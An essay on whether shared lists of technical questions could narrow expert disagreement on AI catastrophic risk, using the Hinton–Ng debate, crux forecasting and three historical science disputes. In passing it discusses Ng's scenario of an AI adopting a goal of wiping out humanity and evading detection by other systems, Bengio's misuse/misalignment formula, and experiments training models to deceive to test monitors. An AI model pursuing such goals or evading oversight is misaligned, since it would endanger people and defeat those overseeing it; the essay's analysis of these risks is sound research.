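# Using shared lists of technical questions to bring experts closer on AI risk

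## The proposal and the reasoning behind it

In June 2023 two computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Ng, recorded a conversation about the dangers of artificial intelligence. Both had helped build the technology, but they disagreed about how dangerous it is. They proposed that AI scientists list the key technical questions, such as whether AI models understand the world, and work toward a shared view of them. They expected this to move the field toward agreement about risk. They disagree most about catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death, human extinction or lasting collapse.

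### The conversation of June 2023

Hinton won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on the neural networks behind today's AI. In 2023 he began to warn about them, saying it was conceivable that humanity is "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence" (quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #5*). But in the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, he acknowledged that people might manage to keep smarter-than-human machines benevolent. Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain and the teaching company Coursera, had long thought such fears misplaced. In 2015 he compared worrying about AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

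On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the Turing Award winners Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed.

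A week later Ng replied in a public letter, *Existential Risk?* (2023). He struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction, though he recognised more immediate risks such as bias, inaccurate outputs, lost jobs and concentrated power. The alarm reminded him of earlier panics over new technologies, but it was more intense and prominent scientists had joined it. He respected some of those scientists highly, so he felt an ethical responsibility to make sure he understood the risk. He asked readers for their arguments and for names of people he should talk to. The conversation with Hinton followed that month.

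AIM's *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution* reports two joint points, one of which was that AI researchers need a consensus on risk like the one climate scientists have on warming. Hinton's reason was that policymakers will ask researchers for technical opinions, and if those opinions are diverse, other people can cherry-pick the ones that suit their agendas. He did not ask for unanimity. Agreement on some of the major threats and their urgency would already improve on a field split into factions.

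The other shared point was that researchers should settle whether chatbots understand what they produce or are only statistical constructs. Hinton thinks they understand. In his account, a language model turns words into features (numerical descriptions of what a word means in context), lets those features interact, and predicts the next word from the result. He thinks brains do something similar. In his view, people who call this mere statistics tend to picture a program that counts which words occur together. He presented these ideas as a personal view that the research community still had to debate.

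The example is an odd choice because Ng and Hinton already agreed on this question. Ng said so in a later letter, *Does AI Understand the World?*, where he wrote that language models do understand the world "to some extent". They still held different views on extinction. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of neural networks, wrote in *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together* that he and Hinton disagree about whether neural networks understand the world but are both deeply worried about AI. Marcus's worries include misinformation, so the two may not fear quite the same thing, though he described most of their concerns as shared. Three people are too few to generalize from, but their views show that experts can agree about whether AI understands the world and disagree about its risks, or the other way around.

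The conversation did not end the disagreement between Hinton and Ng. By late October 2023, Ng had told the *Australian Financial Review* that large technology companies were lying about some AI risks to shut down competition, and Hinton was answering him in public, according to VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate*. They still disagreed in 2026, when Hinton called a 10% risk of human extinction "a not unreasonable estimate" in Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) and Ng blamed AI labs for fearmongering in Buntz's *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (2026).

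### Ultimate questions, cruxes and agendas

Forecasters have terms for how a technical question relates to a judgement about risk. The ultimate question (U) is the one people finally disagree about, such as whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A crux (C) is a question whose answer would change someone's view of the ultimate question. The Forecasting Research Institute used these ideas in a study of 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises the study, which happened to run in April and May 2023, just before Hinton and Ng talked.

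*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models propose cruxes, defines a good crux as a specific question that events can resolve and whose answer would shift beliefs noticeably. In its example, the ultimate question is whether the US will have a recession within two years. Whether investment in AI data centres will plateau or shrink in the next six months is a good candidate, since it is concrete and bears directly on the economy. Whether the Democrats will win the House may also be informative, but its link to a recession is less direct. Whether the economy will "show signs of weakness" sounds the most relevant of the three but is the least useful, because nobody could say when it had been resolved.

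Whether a question is a crux depends on the person, because the same answer may transform one expert's view and leave another's unchanged. A list of interesting questions is therefore not yet a list of cruxes. The same is true of research agendas, which are published lists of questions or problems that a group says should be worked on. Participants in one such agenda, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), scored questions about how to forecast the technology. The two that scored highest in one cluster concerned how to report and share forecasts so that decision makers can use them. Such scores record what a group considers important, but not whether any answer would change the mind of someone who disagrees with the group.

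A conditional forecast is the probability a person gives to one event on the assumption that another has happened. For example, someone can say, "If companies build AI that outperforms people at most tasks, I put the chance of catastrophe at 30%," while thinking that companies will never build such AI.

### Words, facts, causes and values

Experts who disagree about AI risk may be disagreeing about several different things at once, and research helps with only some of them.

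Some of the disagreement is about words, most obviously "understand." For years Ng had avoided the question of whether AI systems understand, and in his letter he assigned it to philosophy, because no widely accepted test separates real understanding from the appearance of it. *Charting the landscape of machine understanding* likewise finds that researchers in AI and machine learning have not agreed on what machine understanding is. Two people can therefore accept every experimental result and still give opposite answers, and more experiments will not help them. They need a definition, or a test that both accept in advance, and any dispute that remains after that is a matter of fact.

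Experts can also mean different things by the ultimate question. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, counts severe damage to human rights and democracy as a catastrophic harm, along with mass death. Ng's published estimate, discussed below, is for extinction alone. Part of any gap between their numbers would therefore come from these different definitions rather than from disagreement about the risk.

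Research helps most with factual questions, such as what a present-day model can do and how fast its abilities are growing. Facts changed Bengio's own mind. He used to put superhuman AI 20 to 100 years away, but after ChatGPT and GPT-4 he cut that to between 5 and 20. Questions about the future are factual too, but research can only narrow the range of answers. Settling them requires waiting, which is a limitation if the answer would arrive too late to act on.

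Some disagreements are about what would cause what. Suppose that someone builds a superhuman AI and it pursues a harmful goal. Ng expects that others would notice and stop it, given how many people in companies, universities and elsewhere are getting better at identifying AI risks. Bengio points out that society's existing protections developed as defences against humans, and he does not know how well they would work against a stronger intelligence. Researchers can test individual steps in such an argument, for instance by checking whether one AI system detects misbehaviour in another. But research can settle causal questions only partly and slowly, because researchers cannot test the whole sequence, and applying results from today's systems to later ones requires further assumptions, which the two sides may also dispute.

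Research on shared technical questions cannot settle disagreements about values. Bengio holds that even a small probability of catastrophe deserves serious attention because the harm would be so large. Ng stresses that the worry itself does harm by keeping students out of the field and drawing lawmakers' limited attention to remote dangers when risky products are already on the market. Researchers could count those students, but the count would not determine how to weigh them against a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction. Two people might agree on every probability and still want different laws, so the consensus on risk that Hinton and Ng hoped for would not automatically be a consensus on policy.

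### When an answer brings people together

The reasoning behind a shared list depends on a piece of elementary probability, the law of total probability, which Dai and colleagues also use. For any ultimate question U and any yes-or-no crux C:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C)

P(U | C) is a person's forecast of U if the answer to C is yes, and P(U | not C) is their forecast if the answer is no. Their overall probability of U is the average of the two, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. So two people can disagree about U because they expect different answers to C or because they draw different conclusions from the same answer.

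Take two invented pairs of experts.

| Expert | P(C) | P(U \| C) | P(U \| not C) | P(U) before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 90% | 30% | 1% | 27.1% |
| Ben | 10% | 30% | 1% | 3.9% |
| Cora | 50% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Dev | 50% | 2% | 0% | 1% |

Ada gives C a 90% chance, so her estimate is 0.9 × 30% plus 0.1 × 1%, or 27.1%. Ben gives C a 10% chance, so his is 0.1 × 30% plus 0.9 × 1%, or 3.9%. They agree completely about what C would imply, even though they are 23.2 points apart and look like members of opposed camps. Learning whether C is true would end their disagreement, because both would go to 30% if it is and to 1% if it isn't. Their gap comes entirely from the 80-point difference in P(C), multiplied by the 29 points between those two estimates.

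Cora and Dev begin 29 points apart, not much further than Ada and Ben. They agree that the answer to C is equally likely to be yes or no. A yes would move Cora to 40% and Dev to 2%, leaving them 38 points apart, and a no would move them to 20% and 0%. The gap they should expect afterwards is the average of 38 and 20, which is still 29. The research would teach each of them something but, on average, bring them no closer.

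C is a crux for Cora and, in a small way, for Dev, who would either double his estimate or drop it to zero. But for them it lacks convergence, the property that matters here. A crux is convergent if two people expect its answer to leave them closer together on the ultimate question, and divergent if they expect its answer to leave them further apart. C is convergent for Ada and Ben, but neither convergent nor divergent for Cora and Dev.

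A shared question helps only when people disagree about its answer and agree, at least roughly, on what the answer would imply. The answer must also matter to them. If Ada and Ben had given U the same probability whichever way C came out, they would have had no gap to close. The question of whether models understand the world fails this test for Hinton and Ng because they gave the same answer. If understanding matters to their dispute at all, it is because they disagree about what follows from it. The question could in principle be convergent for a pair who disagree about understanding, such as Hinton and Marcus, but those two were both worried to begin with.

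Actual arguments about AI risk have more than one step, and the same rule applies to each. Ng set out such an argument a few months after the conversation, in his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng* to a US Senate forum. By then he had spoken with many of the leading people worried about AI and still saw no plausible path to extinction. He divided one scenario into three steps: a top AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity (less than 0.1%), other leading systems fail to detect and stop it (less than 1%), and the first system gains the means to succeed (less than 1%). Multiplying these gives a probability of less than one in ten million over a hundred years. Ng offered this as a hypothetical illustration and conceded that its assumptions were debatable.

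Multiplying the figures is valid if each is a conditional forecast that assumes the earlier steps have happened. For example, an AI that can slip past every other system is probably also better than average at acquiring weapons, so the last figure should be higher than it would be for a randomly chosen AI. The chain also leaves out the "not C" half of the formula, because it treats extinction as impossible if any step fails. That is correct for the single scenario Ng described, but not for AI risk as a whole.

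Bengio published a similar exercise in 2023 from the worried side, as a poll for experts to fill in. With words in place of his letters, it reads:

P(catastrophe) = P(built) × [1 − (1 − P(misuse)) × (1 − P(misaligned))] × [1 − P(defence)]

"Built" means that within ten years people will know how to make a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. "Misuse" means that someone deliberately gives it a catastrophic aim. "Misaligned" means that someone who doesn't intend a catastrophe gives it instructions that make it autonomous and dangerous. "Defence" means that existing protections are enough. The square bracket is the chance that misuse, misalignment or both occur, assuming the two are independent.

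Comparing the formula with Ng's chain suggests where the two men disagree. Ng's scenario has no term for deliberate misuse. If P(misaligned) is his 0.1% and P(misuse) is zero, the middle bracket is 0.1%. Raising P(misuse) to 50% raises the bracket to about 50% and multiplies the final risk by five hundred, with no change in P(misaligned). Ng did discuss malicious use elsewhere in his statement, and judged from conversations with biologists that making a bioweapon remains hard even with AI's help. How much a capable AI would help someone who meant to do harm is therefore a better question for a shared list than whether the AI understands what it is doing.

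Finding such questions by comparing two documents is guesswork, though, and the experts would have to confirm that the answers would move them. The organisers can check whether research can narrow this kind of disagreement at all by looking at the record of earlier disputes about danger. If it can, they first find out where the experts disagree and break the disagreement into questions worded so that evidence can answer them. They then choose the questions whose answers would bring opponents closer, and ask both sides to sign an agenda before anyone knows the results. The opponents test the questions together. Afterwards, someone has to ask the same people the ultimate question again and compare their answers with the ones they gave at the start.

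## Earlier disputes about danger that research helped to settle

In some past disputes about how dangerous something new was, scientists picked out a question, researched it and ended up closer to agreement. Three cases are well documented: genetic engineering in the 1970s, the Antarctic ozone hole in the 1980s, and the long effort to work out how much warming carbon dioxide causes. These cases are a favourable sample, because historians write less about disputes that fade without being resolved, so they can show how research narrows a disagreement about danger but not how often it does.

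### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another. They usually grew this recombinant DNA in *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that multiplies fast and is easy to keep. Its wild relatives live in the human gut, which worried people who worked on infections. In 1971 the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Paul Berg at Stanford to object to his plan to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Berg dropped the plan. In July 1974 he and other leading researchers asked scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments until the hazards were better understood.

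About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to restart the paused recombinant DNA experiments. Donald Fredrickson gives a day-by-day account of the meeting in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). In the summer of 1975 he became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research.

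The cautious side included Andrew Lewis, a virologist who wrote a minority report on his own. He wanted researchers not to work with animal-virus DNA until they had carriers for it that were safe at least in theory. Roy Curtiss, a geneticist at the University of Alabama, had already sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for restrictions that were in places tighter than Berg's. On the other side, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg feared that the recommendations would become law. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had helped to launch the pause and now wanted to end it. Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist and one of the organisers, stood up and asked him what had changed in six months.

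By then biologists had something like a shared list. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, counts eleven hazards under discussion in 1973, including new plant diseases and the spread of antibiotic resistance. Two concerned K12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used. The first was whether foreign DNA could make K12 cause disease. The second was whether K12, which most biologists thought too weak to survive outside a laboratory, could pass harmful DNA to its hardier wild relatives before it died.

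Nobody at Asilomar could answer either question, so the participants agreed on what to do in the meantime. Berg later recalled that the debate shifted when someone suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and matching the precautions to it. Participants who disagreed about whether the research was dangerous could still agree that some experiments were riskier than others. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, also suggested breeding bacteria that would die if they escaped. When Berg called the final vote, only four or five people opposed the statement. In it, the participants also called for experiments to find out whether the organisms could escape and spread.

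The first serious attempt at an answer came in June 1977, when some fifty specialists, many of them in gut infections and epidemics, met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review existing evidence. To cause an epidemic, a bacterium has to settle in the gut, withstand the body's defences, do damage and spread to the next person. K12 lacked most of these abilities, and one inserted fragment of DNA was very unlikely to supply them all. The chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, reported unanimous agreement that such an insertion could not turn K12 into an epidemic pathogen. Fredrickson points out that a working group at Asilomar had made similar calculations two years earlier, but the debate had moved too fast for people to absorb them.

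The second attempt was an experiment by Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, of the NIH's infectious disease institute. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and causes tumours in newborn rodents. Their group put the virus's complete DNA into K12 and gave the bacteria to mice. If K12 could deliver a working tumour virus to an animal, it should have done so in this test. The rules at first required the strictest containment for such work, and Time's *DOOMSDAY* described the sealed white trailer prepared for it, behind barbed wire on the NIH campus.

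The researchers also needed to know what polyoma DNA could do without bacteria. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, found that injecting a thousandth of a microgram or less was enough to infect a mouse, though the bare DNA was ten thousand to a hundred thousand times less efficient than whole virus particles. Mice that ate microgram quantities, at least a thousand times the infective injected dose, did not become infected.

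The main results appeared in *Science* in March 1979. Mice that swallowed or were injected with live bacteria carrying the viral DNA did not become infected. Injecting a bacterial virus that carried two joined copies of the polyoma DNA did infect some mice, but far less easily than polyoma itself. European scientists spent about two years running their own version of the experiment in cultured mouse cells. None of their recombinant molecules was as infective as plain polyoma DNA, and most were much less so, according to Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*.

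Most biologists found all this reassuring, but Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued in *Nature* in December 1979 that the injections gave cause for concern, because a tumour virus had reached an animal by a route that does not exist in nature. Other tests had found weakened strains surviving in people's guts at higher levels than expected. These objections bear more on the second question about K12, whether it could pass DNA to other bacteria, than on whether it could start an epidemic.

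Several people who had raised the alarm changed their minds. Curtiss is the clearest example. He had asked for tighter rules in 1974 and then spent much of his time building a disabled strain, but in April 1977 he wrote to Fredrickson that he no longer thought ordinary work with K12 was dangerous. By the start of 1979, Singer was complaining that the NIH was relaxing its rules too slowly.

Regulators acted without waiting for any of this. An NIH committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules the day after the meeting, and full guidelines followed in June 1976. They prohibited some experiments and required special laboratories for others. Congress considered several bills but passed none, while Cambridge, Massachusetts, added its own requirements. The NIH relaxed its guidelines in December 1978, about four and a half years after Berg's letter and three months before the mouse results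 appeared in print. Rowe and Martin worked at the NIH, so the agency presumably knew of their findings. But the published grounds for the change were mostly expert reviews at Falmouth and at a January 1978 workshop in Ascot, England, where virologists concluded that cloning a virus's DNA was no riskier than handling the virus.

Competition also led to looser rules. Cassata and de Chadarevian describe how the European Molecular Biology Organization, a private society of leading researchers, feared falling behind the United States. It commissioned its risk experiments partly in the hope of loosening the rules, so researchers who wanted the restrictions gone were testing whether they were necessary. The organization then told an NIH hearing that the American rules were too strict, while newspapers reported that Europeans were already doing work that Americans could not.

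The historian Susan Wright objects more broadly, in *Molecular Politics*, that Asilomar set a pattern by treating the issue as a technical one for biomedical researchers to resolve. The organisers had set aside biological weapons and the question of whether to do the research at all. Later workshops narrowed the issue further, to whether K12 could cause an epidemic. Much uncertainty about other hazards remained when the controls were lifted, so Wright attributes the change more to the interests of scientists and industry, and to the political climate, than to evidence.

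James Lewis (2009) defends the narrow focus, arguing that Asilomar succeeded because the organisers dealt only with the immediate threat to public health, which science could in principle assess, and left the ethical issues to be discussed elsewhere. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on the NIH committee, writes in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the caution was reasonable given what people knew in 1975 and delayed the field by two or three years at most.

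Both sides have a point, and they are partly talking about different people. Someone who feared an accidental epidemic and someone who dismissed the idea could agree on what would follow if K12 was harmless, so for them that question was a convergent crux. Someone who feared weapons, or who objected to scientists regulating themselves, had no reason to change their mind. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, had sent the meeting an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the work alone. Experiments on mice could not have answered that objection. It would be a mistake to report agreement on the epidemic question as agreement that the technology was safe in every respect.

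### The ozone hole

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were the standard gases in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would drift up into the stratosphere, break apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, the gas that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. By the early 1980s most models implied a modest loss of ozone over many decades.

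In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that ozone over their station at Halley Bay was falling sharply every spring. The October average had dropped from about 300 to about 200 Dobson units, the usual measure of the ozone overhead. No model had predicted the drop, and within about a year scientists had proposed three kinds of explanation.

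The chemical explanation came in several versions. In the one that lasted, which Susan Solomon and colleagues published in 1986, the ozone loss depends on thin clouds that form in the extreme cold of the polar winter. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is in two compounds that do not harm ozone. These compounds react with each other on the surface of the cloud particles and release chlorine gas, which sunlight splits into single atoms when it returns in spring. Each atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and becomes chlorine monoxide. Further reactions free the chlorine to start again, so one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules.

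Some meteorologists thought the ozone was being moved rather than destroyed. Ka-Kit Tung and colleagues proposed in 1986 that ozone-poor air was rising from below over the pole in spring. Linwood Callis and Murali Natarajan argued that strong solar activity around 1980 had produced extra nitrogen oxides high in the atmosphere, which also destroy ozone.

What made the dispute tractable was that each theory implied different amounts of gases that people could measure:

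- If chlorine was responsible, the hole should contain a lot of chlorine monoxide and very little nitrogen oxide, because nitrogen oxides would tie the chlorine up again.
- If air was rising, the hole should be rich in gases that come from the ground, such as nitrous oxide, and chlorine monoxide should be unremarkable.
- If the Sun was responsible, nitrogen oxides should be high.

All sides could also see what followed. CFCs were to blame on the first theory and not on the other two.

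Solomon led the first expedition, to McMurdo Station, between August and November 1986. Its ground instruments found little nitrogen dioxide, which counted heavily against the solar theory. They also found unusually high levels of chlorine compounds. Balloon measurements showed that the ozone loss was roughly 12 to 20 kilometres up, where the clouds form. In October, while still in Antarctica, Solomon told reporters that chemistry was probably the cause. Supporters of the motion theory thought this was premature, with some reason, because ground measurements could not show in detail whether the ozone loss was in the same air as the chlorine.

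In August and September 1987, NASA ran a larger campaign, with meteorologists as well as chemists on the science team. It flew two aircraft out of Punta Arenas, in Chile. One was an ER-2, a converted spy plane that could fly into the ozone hole at an altitude of about 18 kilometres. It carried an instrument that James Anderson's group at Harvard had built to measure chlorine monoxide.

Inside the hole the instrument recorded about one part per billion of chlorine monoxide, more than a hundred times the normal level. In late August chlorine monoxide was already high there, but ozone had hardly dropped. By mid-September, along the same route, ozone fell steeply wherever chlorine monoxide rose, and the pattern held even for small fluctuations. Other instruments found low nitrous oxide, which meant that the air had come down from above, whereas the motion theory required rising air. Motion still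 mattered, because the polar winds isolate the air and keep it cold enough for the clouds, but it could not explain the loss without chlorine.

The clearest results from those flights came on 16 September 1987, the same day that 24 countries signed a treaty in Montreal committing them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The negotiators had relied on the general theory of how chlorine affects ozone and on forecasts of global ozone loss. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* that they had deliberately ignored the ozone hole because its cause was still in dispute. The campaign's full results appeared in special issues of the *Journal of Geophysical Research* in 1989.

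In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a review by more than a hundred scientists under NASA's Robert Watson, concluded that the evidence strongly pointed to man-made chlorine as the main cause of the hole. It also found that ozone had begun to thin over the populated middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere. Early that month the chairman of DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, had told US senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. Within three weeks, after the panel had reported, the company announced it would stop making CFCs. The dispute had lasted just under three years, from Farman's paper to the panel's report. In 1990 the treaty's members agreed to phase out the main CFCs.

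### Climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity is how much the planet eventually warms if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles. In 1979 a US National Academy of Sciences panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney put it at about 3°C, give or take 1.5. The panel had two main groups of computer models. Syukuro Manabe's gave about 2°C and James Hansen's about 4°C, and the panel allowed roughly another half a degree at each end. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the research for governments, raised the lower limit to 2°C in 2007 but returned to the 1979 range of 1.5 to 4.5°C in 2013.

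Richard Lindzen, a meteorologist at MIT, argued that clouds would offset much of the warming and hold it near or below 1°C. At the other extreme, a 2005 experiment that ran thousands of variants of one climate model on volunteers' home computers produced sensitivities above 11°C. Where the true value lay mattered because a sensitivity of 1.5°C would have given governments far more time than one of 4.5°C.

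Part of the reason it stayed wide is arithmetic. Doubled carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2°C if nothing else changed, but a warmer planet has more water vapour, less ice and different clouds, and these feed back on the temperature. If *f* is the combined strength of the feedbacks, then

sensitivity = 1.2°C ÷ (1 − *f*)

Warming is 2.4°C when *f* is 0.5, 3°C when it is 0.6 and 4°C when it is 0.7. Each equal increase in *f* adds more warming than the last, so modest uncertainty about clouds, the least understood feedback, makes the upper end of the range very uncertain. Better computers did not remove this uncertainty, because clouds are too small for global models to represent directly.

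Records of past climate did not settle how sensitive the climate is to carbon dioxide either. The world had warmed by about 1°C since the nineteenth century, but burning coal and oil had also released sulphate particles that reflect sunlight, and nobody knew exactly how much warming they had offset. Records of ice ages were also uncertain. In 2013, studies of recent warming pointed to low values and many models to higher ones, so the IPCC widened its range and declined to name a best estimate.

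No single measurement ended this, as the aircraft had ended the argument about the hole. Steven Sherwood and 24 colleagues, working under the World Climate Research Programme, instead asked what value could fit all the evidence at once. The project grew out of a workshop in 2015, and the paper, *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, came out in 2020. It drew on three bodies of evidence: the physics of individual feedbacks, warming since the nineteenth century, and climates of the distant past. For each one the group worked out how probable the evidence would be if the sensitivity were 2°C, 3°C, 4°C and so on. Then they multiplied:

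P(*S* | all evidence) ∝ P(*S*) × P(physics | *S*) × P(recent warming | *S*) × P(past climates | *S*)

*S* is the sensitivity, and P(*S*) is the probability one would give it before seeing the evidence. The multiplication works only if the errors in the three lines of evidence are roughly independent, so that a mistake about clouds does not also distort the ice-age estimate. Combining the estimates then reduces the uncertainty even if no single method improves. For example, if three independent methods each gave 3°C with a standard error of 1.5°C, the combined estimate would be 3°C with a standard error of about 0.9°C.

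The evidence was stronger against very low sensitivities than against high ones, which helped narrow the range. A very low value would have required something to be wrong with all three bodies of evidence. The recent record could not exclude high sensitivities, because the cooling particles might have hidden a lot of warming. The last ice age made high sensitivities less plausible, since they imply that the planet was colder then than the evidence indicates. The main calculation gave a two-in-three chance that the sensitivity lies between 2.6 and 3.9°C. When the group changed its starting beliefs and allowed for errors it might have missed, the range widened to 2.3 to 4.5°C, so the amount of narrowing depended partly on assumptions. In 2021 the IPCC relied heavily on this work and gave a "likely" range of 2.5 to 4°C, where "likely" means at least a 66% chance.

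This narrowing came 42 years after the Charney report, and the middle of the range had not moved. The people who changed position were mainly the assessors, who had been unwilling to narrow the range in 2013. Lindzen, for example, continued to argue for a low figure.

Governments had meanwhile signed climate treaties in 1992, 1997 and 2015. They could do so because scientists had agreed much sooner on a different question, whether people were causing the warming. In 1995 the IPCC found a discernible human influence on the climate, and by 2007 it put the chance that people had caused most of the recent warming above 90%. Hinton was presumably referring to this agreement when he said that AI researchers need the kind of consensus climate scientists have. The same scientists' estimates of how much warming to expect spanned a threefold range for four decades.

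### What helped, and whether AI risk has it

| | Recombinant DNA | Ozone hole | Climate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Question** | Can foreign DNA turn K12 into an epidemic germ? | Chlorine, air motion or the Sun? | How much warming from doubled CO₂? |
| **Evidence that counted** | Expert review; mice given bacteria carrying a tumour virus | Gases measured inside the hole | Three bodies of evidence combined |
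| **Time taken** | About 5 years | About 3 years | About 42 years |
| **Policy before the answer** | Pause, then strict guidelines | Treaty to halve CFC use | Three climate treaties |
| **Left open** | Gene transfer, misuse, who decides | How far ozone would thin elsewhere | A range still 1.5°C wide |

In all three cases governments or funders acted before the experts had finished, so a shared list of questions about AI does not have to be a reason to postpone policy. But acting early can also cause problems. Fredrickson writes that the Asilomar restrictions hampered the research that could have measured the risk. The 1976 guidelines also lacked a clear procedure for changing them, which Walters considers a bigger fault than their strictness. The revised version had one, as Singer explains in *Interview with Dr. Maxine F. Singer* (Yanow, 1979), and the NIH then updated its rules every few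 months. Provisional rules work best if they include a way to revise them and exempt the people testing whether they are needed.

The ozone dispute was the quickest of the three to be settled, and in it rival theories predicted different readings from the same instrument. Debates about AI risk mostly lack such predictions. Hinton and Ng have each said what they expect in the long run, but neither has named a result from the next two years that his own view rules out and the other's allows, though nothing prevents them from doing so. The ozone researchers did not start with neat predictions either, and worked them out within about a year because they had an expedition to plan. None of the three cases was strictly an adversarial collaboration of the kind psychologists and neuroscientists have since tried, but the 1987 flights came close.

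AI researchers have one advantage over the biologists in that their experiments are fast and cheap. A laboratory can put a model through thousands of trials in a day, without mice or a sealed trailer. The design of the polyoma experiment also suits AI research well. Rowe and Martin built the worst case they could think of, under containment, and tested whether it did any harm. Researchers can do much the same with a model by deliberately training it to deceive and checking whether other systems catch it, which is one of the steps in Ng's argument.

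The results of such an experiment are harder to apply to future AI systems. The K12 strain was the same in 1979 as in 1975, so a finding about it stayed true. AI models change every few months, and the systems that Hinton fears most do not exist yet, so a reassuring result may hold only for the model tested. Ozone researchers understood the chain of reactions leading from the gas they measured to the damage they feared, but AI researchers have no comparable theory linking a test score to a catastrophe. They also have no record of large past events to check their predictions against, as climate researchers have with the ice ages. In these respects AI risk looks more like climate sensitivity than like the ozone hole. If so, a realistic hope is that several imperfect kinds of evidence will gradually rule out the extremes, though that could take longer than policymakers have.

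Recombinant DNA research and AI also differ in who runs the tests. The US government funded most recombinant DNA research, so a scientist who ignored the guidelines risked losing a grant. The NIH could also pay for experiments whose results its own researchers might not like. Private companies build the leading AI models and control much of the access to them, and they have more at stake in the answers than Rowe and Martin did. Wright's objection to the DNA tests would apply more strongly to a list of AI questions that the companies chose and answered by themselves.

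Finally, people on both sides have to agree in advance on what an answer would imply. The ozone scientists did, largely because the chemistry supported few other interpretations. In the K12 dispute, the two sides agreed only on what the answers would imply about accidental epidemics. Organisers cannot assume such agreement among AI experts, since Hinton and Ng agree that models understand the world but draw different conclusions about the danger. Organisers cannot test future systems today, but they can ask each expert what a given result would change. To do that, they first need to know where the experts disagree.

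## Finding where experts disagree and breaking it into questions

Organisers can send experts a questionnaire, analyse their public statements, interview them, or get those who disagree to talk to each other. These methods run roughly from cheapest to most expensive, and the more expensive ones usually get closer to a question that research could answer.

### Surveys

More than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems, as Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. The result doesn't show why they favour this. One researcher may worry about job losses and another about extinction, and they would need different lists of technical questions.

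AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016 and asks them directly about extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports answers from 2,778 of them, collected in October 2023. The project asked each for the chance that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One version of the question had no time limit, another set a limit of a hundred years, and a third named people's inability to control AI as the cause. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the version. The project ran the survey again in 2024 and presents the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

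A median doesn't show the disagreement that organisers are looking for. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania cites a survey from December 2024 in which the median estimate of the risk of extinction or extreme disempowerment was 10%. A quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more, so they did not share a view that it was about 10%.

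For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London wrote to 99,516 people who had published AI papers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for probabilities. About 11% of the answers concerned malicious use, 10% misuse, 9% misinformation and 7% jobs. Only 3% concerned existential risk, and the team presents this as a corrective to the attention long-term dangers receive.

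The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers, since it counted worries about alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) and control separately, at 4%. The researchers' views on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, are more useful for finding the source of the disagreement. About half thought AGI was inevitable, and 5% of them worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who thought it was not inevitable. The second group was five times as likely to name hype as its main worry.

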